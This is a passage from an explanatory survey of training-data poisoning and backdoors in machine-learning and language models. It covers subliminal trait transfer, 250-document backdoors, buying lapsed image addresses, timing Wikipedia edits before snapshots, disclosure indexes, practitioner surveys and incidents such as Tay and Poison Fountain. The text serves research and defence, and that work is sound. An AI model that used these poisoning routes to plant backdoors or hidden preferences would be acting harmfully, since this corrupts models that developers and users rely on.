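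This makes substitute data useful to an attacker in a way that the 250-document result does not suggest. An attacker who tested the bird poison on a substitute model without adding clean examples would conclude that it hardly worked. To predict its real effect, they would need clean data for the same kind of task as the victim's.

The share of poison still matters for availability attacks. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how far poison raises a language model's perplexity on clean text. Suppose poison makes up a small share ε of the data, the loss is smooth and the clean model is at the minimum of the clean loss. The parameters then move by about −εH⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian and g is the difference between the loss gradients on poisoned and clean data. The gradient of the clean loss is zero at its minimum, so the damage grows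 with ε². With ten times as much clean data, a fixed number of poisoned documents would do about a hundredth of the damage.

In Halder and colleagues' pretraining runs, the damage scaled as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare, highly informative examples, which the smooth calculation leaves out. The damage still depended on the share of poison, since ordinary text gives the model plenty of evidence about how to predict ordinary text.

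### When the starting parameters matter

The victim's parameters matter much more in subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated text. In the original experiments, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on them. The student then often named the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A preference for owls passed between copies of the same model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

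Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Let θ₀ be the parameters that teacher and student have in common, and suppose the teacher's training moves them by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the number prompts then change by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

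ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. Its inner product with the teacher's own change is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. If the teacher took a small gradient step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step also increases its own preference for owls or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. This holds whatever the prompts are about.

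For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Raising a to 0.1 in the teacher also raises its output on numbers to 0.1. A student that learns to match this output by gradient descent raises a and b equally, to 0.05 each, and so acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student is instead a different model, whose preference for owls is a − b, the same training leaves that preference at 0.

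*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step, close to the shared starting point, whereas real fine-tuning takes many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) checked the later steps on a small digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher was trained to recognise digits. The student started from the same parameters and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

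The gradient for matching the extra outputs was almost at right angles to the gradient for recognising digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine tended to be slightly positive through most of training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, although it matched the extra outputs just as well.

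Some transfer remains when the teacher and student don't share a starting point, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* measures how much in many pairs of 160-million-parameter models. The table shows how often the student's final preference for the teacher's animal exceeded every control student's, and the median rise in the probability of naming the animal in those runs.

| How teacher and student were related | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
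|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random start, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

An attacker would therefore want the exact model that the victim is about to fine-tune. A model pretrained from the same random parameters, but with the data in a different order, was a much worse teacher. In a second family of models, the difference was smaller, with a median rise of 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 when both the initial random parameters and the pretraining data differed. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden preferences can also pass between models from different families.

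The attacker can generate the text by running a copy of the model, without reading its parameters. But even the right copy does not guarantee success. Nief and colleagues transferred a preference for wolves to a copy of a Qwen model, which then named wolves 50% of the time when the test prompt began with the same standard introduction as the training examples. Without that introduction, the figure was 13%, close to the original model's 9%.

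Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* disputes that this is a general rule, because one of its small models showed transfer with full fine-tuning. Either way, the attacker's chances depend on both w and how the victim fine-tunes, which is part of M.

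Planted text also carries less information than the teacher's full outputs. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word in unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in that network's outputs, but students trained only on the words the teacher wrote, which are all a poisoner can plant, explained none of it.

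### Knowledge that researchers have yet to vary

In the main pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, every attacker knew equally little about the victim model, so the experiments did not measure how much knowing more would help. An attacker with the training data might need fewer than 250 poisoned documents to plant the gibberish backdoor. Testing this would require pretraining large models many times.

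Knowing the data may matter more for subtler goals. The gibberish and agent backdoors both tie a fixed kind of output to a trigger, and the model learns little about that trigger from clean text. But an attacker who wants a model to give slanted answers about a well-known company has to compete with all the other training text about that company. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison can plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding a different security flaw to each program an agent edits.

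An attacker also may not know how the model will be trained after the poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training. They did not test realistic safety training. Hu and colleagues did train their agents on safety preferences, but they only used models of up to 4 billion parameters and left out the extra stage of high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining. Neither study compared an attacker who knew the later training with one who did not.

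The knowledge tuple also omits the filter that decides which documents enter the training set. These pretraining experiments add the poison after filtering, so knowing the filter's rules gives an attacker no advantage in them. If a filter removed 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 in the training set would have to get 25,000 to the filter, while one who knew how to pass it would need only 250.

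## What real attackers can find out: measurements, incidents and surveys

The researchers in these experiments chose what the attackers knew. Real attackers can learn much more about some items of the knowledge tuple than about others. Anyone can download large parts of the data that developers train on, along with the parameters of many finished models, but few companies disclose how they filter their data or in what proportions they mix it.

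### Public training data

People who compile very large image datasets usually publish only a list of web addresses for the images, each with a caption. A developer who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images from those addresses, and the content at an address can change while the list stays the same.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten web-scale datasets. Some of the web addresses listed in them had lapsed, so an outsider could have taken those addresses over and put up different pictures. For $60 a year, an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 750 million images. For $1,000, an outsider could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, 0.10% of COYO-700M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of faces. Older lists contain more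 lapsed addresses, but $1,000 would have been enough to control 0.1% of COYO-700M even on the day it was released, because addresses had lapsed during the nearly one year its compilers spent collecting it.

These shares are far below the 20% budgets of the early experiments, but 0.01% of LAION-400M is still about 40,000 images. To test what an attacker could do with fewer, the researchers trained an image-and-text model on a copy of the dataset in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%. They could not change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of cases. When the goal was to make a safety filter classify a chosen image as indecent, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

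The attacker in this study needs only the published list, and has no inside knowledge of the people who compile, download or train on the data. The list contains every caption, and the attacker can download most of the images just as the victim will. In the tuple notation, the attacker therefore has nearly all of D itself, rather than a substitute D̂. The attacker doesn't know who will train on the dataset or which part of it they will keep. The researchers bought some of the lapsed addresses, made them return only an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also found that developers rarely download the largest lists whole, and instead select smaller subsets from them.

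### Knowing when the data is collected

On Wikipedia, an attacker can edit almost any article but can't keep the edit in place, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on complete snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month, and an edit that is present when the copy is made stays in that snapshot permanently.

The copying followed a regular, public schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when a given article would be copied, to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits would have got into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. By comparison, an edit made at a random time that lasts an hour has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in one of the two monthly copies. The researchers based their estimates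 on past edits and changed nothing on the site. They expect that bans and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below their estimates.

The knowledge tuple doesn't include the time of collection, which matters more for this attack than any of the tuple's four items. An attacker who had the whole training set and the finished model's parameters but didn't know the collection schedule would lose most of their edits before anyone copied them.

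Both weaknesses have remedies. To guard against changed images, a dataset's compiler can publish a *cryptographic hash* of each image, a short code that no longer matches if anything in the file changes. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and the researchers added a way to check them to the most popular download program. The check also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

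For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying pages in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of the articles from a single malicious edit. The random order works much like the hidden seed in the subsampling proofs. Another option is to hold each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors can correct it.

### What developers disclose

Developers of large language models seldom publish a list that an attacker could work from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Twenty of these cover training data, including details an attacker would want to know, such as its main sources, how it was filtered, and its mix of languages and subjects.

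The companies averaged 40.7 out of 100, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added new companies. Some of the decline is real, since companies withdrew information they used to publish. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so how much an outsider knows about a model depends heavily on which company made it.

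Developers can publish a model's parameters without publishing its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release the parameters of their main models, but they averaged 30 on the index. Two other developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. An attacker can therefore have an exact copy of w and still know little about the D that produced it. For an attacker who wants to poison the fine-tuning of such a model, w is often more useful than D.

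European law will make some training data easier to identify. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used, say when their crawlers collected data, and list the 10% of web domains that supplied the most content, though small companies can list fewer. They need only describe private datasets in general terms, and they can give the total amount of data in broad ranges.

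From a summary of this kind, an attacker can learn which websites are worth trying and roughly how often a developer returns to them, but not what happens to a page afterwards. The template covers how developers respect copyright and remove illegal content, but not their rules for discarding low-quality text or the weight of each source in the final mixture. For an attacker planting a backdoor that works with 250 documents, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the discarding rules are probably the most valuable information still hidden. The attacker can't easily find out which documents got through.

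### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

The companies in the transparency index are a small part of the industry, and most machine-learning systems are very different from chatbots. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work directly with AI models or their data. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and included questions about what a third party could access.

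| | Closed to outsiders | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Sending inputs to the model | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing its outputs | 37% | 49.1% |

The rows add up to less than 100% partly because 70 people answered only some of the questions. The most common arrangement, which 32.8% reported, lets outsiders only send inputs and see outputs. 25.1% kept everything closed, and 1.8%, or about five people, left all four open, which is roughly what a white-box attacker would need.

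Closed training data can still come from public sources. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, at least 42% used public sources and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from them, while 47% used none. The parameters are also less private than the second row suggests, because 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned someone else's models, and an outsider may be able to get the same models.

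Methods are easier to guess. Almost 89% of respondents built their systems with open-source code, so an attacker can expect a standard learner with standard settings, without knowing exactly which. There is no usable figure for features. The researchers asked how secret the encoding of inputs was, on a scale from 1 to 100, but dropped the question because the answers clustered uninformatively around 50. A figure would have been useful, because not knowing the features weakened the attack on the Android detector more than not knowing the data did.

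The survey measures access to the real training set, but not how easily an outsider could find similar data, which matters more to an attacker with a substitute model. A company may keep its training photographs private even though anyone can find thousands of similar ones online. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that rough knowledge of the data may be enough for some attacks, but their summary of attack requirements still lists the training data for poisoning and backdoors. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes and the patch in BadNets are both exceptions to this requirement.

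The respondents were mostly in Europe and North America, and the researchers estimated the margin of error at about six percentage points. Respondents could report only the routes of attack they knew about, so the true exposure may be greater.

### How much of the data attackers could change

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with what researchers assume, using the literature survey by Cinà and colleagues. Of 16 papers on poisoning in that survey, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 used the same range and the other 12 stayed below it.

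In practice, that range was the least common. About 30% of respondents used no public data, 20% used some but less than 10%, and at most 11% used between 10% and 30%. The rest either relied heavily on public data or did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic threat models are often "too generous" to the attacker.

The real gap is probably wider than it looks in this comparison. The survey counts all data from public sources as data an outsider could alter, but an outsider can alter only a little of it. Someone who spent $1,000 on lapsed addresses would have controlled well under 1% of any dataset that Carlini and colleagues studied. Most outsiders therefore couldn't poison 20% of a dataset, even when all the data is public. This is a serious objection to availability attacks that need to poison that much, but a weaker one to backdoors in language models, where the number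 of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

Only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the training data and the test inputs, which a backdoor attack requires. But this figure again counts only direct access to the final training set and leaves out data an attacker might plant at a public source.

### Incidents

Cinà and colleagues cite several incidents as evidence that people already poison real systems. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, picked up offensive statements from users in 2016, and Chinese and Korean chatbots had similar problems. Someone showed how to corrupt a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Extremists posted pictures of portable ovens under an antisemitic label to distort Google's image search. An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), described various attacks to practitioners and asked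 how relevant each was to their work. According to Grosse and colleagues, it also found real cases of poisoning.

The people who misled the chatbots and the image search seem to have needed to know only that the systems learned from whatever the public typed or uploaded. They do not seem to have needed the training set, architecture or parameters. These incidents resemble the dictionary attack more than gradient-based attacks, and the "poison" in Tay's case was what its users said to it.

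Evidence of more deliberate attacks on large datasets is hard to find. Carlini and colleagues looked for web addresses that had changed owner and now served different images. They found one in a dataset whose original images they still had, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. The search covered two datasets and one way of poisoning them, so it can't rule out attacks on other datasets or by other methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on backdoors, still describes poisoning web-scale data as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

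Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to feed faulty code to the crawlers that gather training data. Its website, quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), gives its aim as "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to an anonymous source who spoke to *The Register*, its members work for major US AI companies. If that is true, some of them may know how their employers filter data, which would set them apart from ordinary outsiders. There is no public sign that they have used such knowledge, and the plan requires only that crawlers visit the pages.

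Whether the campaign has harmed any model is unknown. Landymore wrote at the launch that it was unclear how many websites would take part and how easily companies could filter the material out. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement with the same aim, but no measured effect on a model seems to be public. The campaign aims to make models worse in general, and in Halder and colleagues' experiments that kind of damage depended on the share of poison in the data, so a few hundred bad files would probably not do much.

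In November 2026, Microsoft warned about a later stage of training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. It describes what such poison can do but doesn't establish that anyone has used it against a real company, so it should not go on the same list as Tay. On the same day, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reported on separate Microsoft research on putting a backdoor into a model by editing its parameters directly. Microsoft had not seen that technique in use either, and it isn't training-data poisoning because it leaves the training data alone.

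Companies worried about poisoning well before most of this. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, which were asked which single attack would affect them most. Ten named poisoning, six named model theft, four named a backdoored model, and only two named the altered inputs that most academic work then studied. (The printed answers add up to 29, so one of the counts is slightly off.) Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to protect their systems.

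These numbers reflect poisoning's reputation more than its risk. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and the researchers suspect that poisoning came first because everyone had heard of Tay. One financial company worried that its product recommendations could be poisoned as Tay was. However, only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst, whose main concerns were fraudulent emails and malware, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Most of the sample worked in security-sensitive fields and had mature machine-learning projects, so the rest of the industry was probably even less prepared.

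### Should research assume the worst?

Researchers who give the attacker full knowledge are following a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. A cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Huang and colleagues applied the rule to machine learning, and the argument for doing so is mostly practical. A company cannot be sure that its data and code will stay private when employees leave, suppliers handle the files and its own engineers publish their methods, and it usually won't know when something has leaked. If a defence holds against an informed attacker, the company doesn't have to guess what the attacker knows.

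Cinà and colleagues say that the white-box setting allows a worst-case analysis and is particularly useful for testing defences, although they concede that it does not always represent practical cases. The analysis covers the worst case only if the attack tested is the most damaging one possible, and Demontis and colleagues' white-box attacks often were not.

The opposing view is that the worst case has drawn attention away from the attacks that actually happen. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore had little reason to prioritise the defences in academic papers. Grosse and colleagues take up their point that real attackers and defenders both consider costs. An attacker who can get what they want with a fraudulent email will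 not spend weeks optimising poisoned data, and a company that pays for protection against such data may have less to spend on securing its email.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an attacker has no access to the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector and cannot normally query it. It adds that the features constrain one another so tightly that many computed attacks would be impossible to carry out. It cites Apruzzese and others as finding no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade such a detector. Defences against gradient attacks take substantial resources to run, so they may not be worth using in this field.

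The intrusion example carries over only partly to poisoning. It concerns evasion, where the attacker needs the gradients of a finished model on someone else's computer. A poisoner has to work without the victim's finished model anyway, and a substitute can be nearly as good, so lack of access is a much weaker obstacle for the poisoner than for the intruder.

The record of incidents is also a biased sample. Everyone could see that Tay had gone wrong, but a targeted attack that changes the label of one photograph without affecting the model's other behaviour may never be discovered. Crude attacks will therefore dominate any list of known cases, even if subtle ones are not rare. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners whether they would notice an attack, but those answers were also unusable. The two main critiques are not entirely independent, since Apruzzese and colleagues trace their paper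 back to a July 2022 research seminar that opened with Grosse's talk on her practitioner survey.

Much of the disagreement goes away once an attacker's knowledge is separated from their capability, meaning how much data they can alter. The strongest figures in Grosse and colleagues' paper are about capability. It would be consistent to assume an attacker who knows everything but can plant only one example in 100,000. The two should be treated differently because knowledge that leaks once stays available, while every poisoned example has to get through the collection process separately. A test with 20% poison is not reliably harder for a defence than one with a handful of poisoned examples, since the larger amount may be easier to spot.

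### A secret sample as a key

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security may depend on a secret key but not on a secret method. Deng and colleagues argue that a hidden training sample is comparable to a key, because their data-oblivious attacker lacks only the outcome of a random draw. They write that secret randomness protects a cipher in the same way, and that this differs from the "security through obscurity" that security engineers reject. If hiding the sample makes poisoning harder, companies would also have a selfish reason to protect their users' privacy, which they otherwise tend to see as a cost.

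The comparison with a key fits some systems better than others. It suits the case Deng and colleagues have in mind, where organisations use cryptographic methods to train a model jointly and each sees only its own records. A model trained on a public list of images has no secret sample. Even a hidden sample differs from a key, because a hospital cannot pick its patients at random or replace them after a leak. An unpublished training set may not stay secret either. With *membership inference*, an attacker can use a model's outputs to work out whether a particular example was in its training data, and 37.3% of Grosse and colleagues' respondents exposed the inputs and outputs that this requires.

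The hidden seed in Blanc and Valiant's subsampling is more like a key, since the developer picks it and can change it for every training run. But their formula requires far more data than most developers have.

Keeping training data secret can hinder attackers, but it also makes poison harder for outsiders to find. Auditors, regulators and researchers want to know where a model's data came from, and they ask for nearly the same facts that an attacker would. Carlini and colleagues could look for real attacks only because the lists were public and someone had kept the original images. Nobody outside the company could do the same for a private training set, and hashes help independent users only if they can get the list that the hashes belong to.

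Timing eases this conflict somewhat. A poisoner has to act before training, whereas an auditor can start afterwards, so disclosing the sources once a model is finished doesn't help anyone poison that model. The EU allows this by giving developers until the model goes on the market to publish their summaries. But developers usually return to the same websites and reuse much of the same data, so a summary of one model's training data is a good forecast of what will go into the next.
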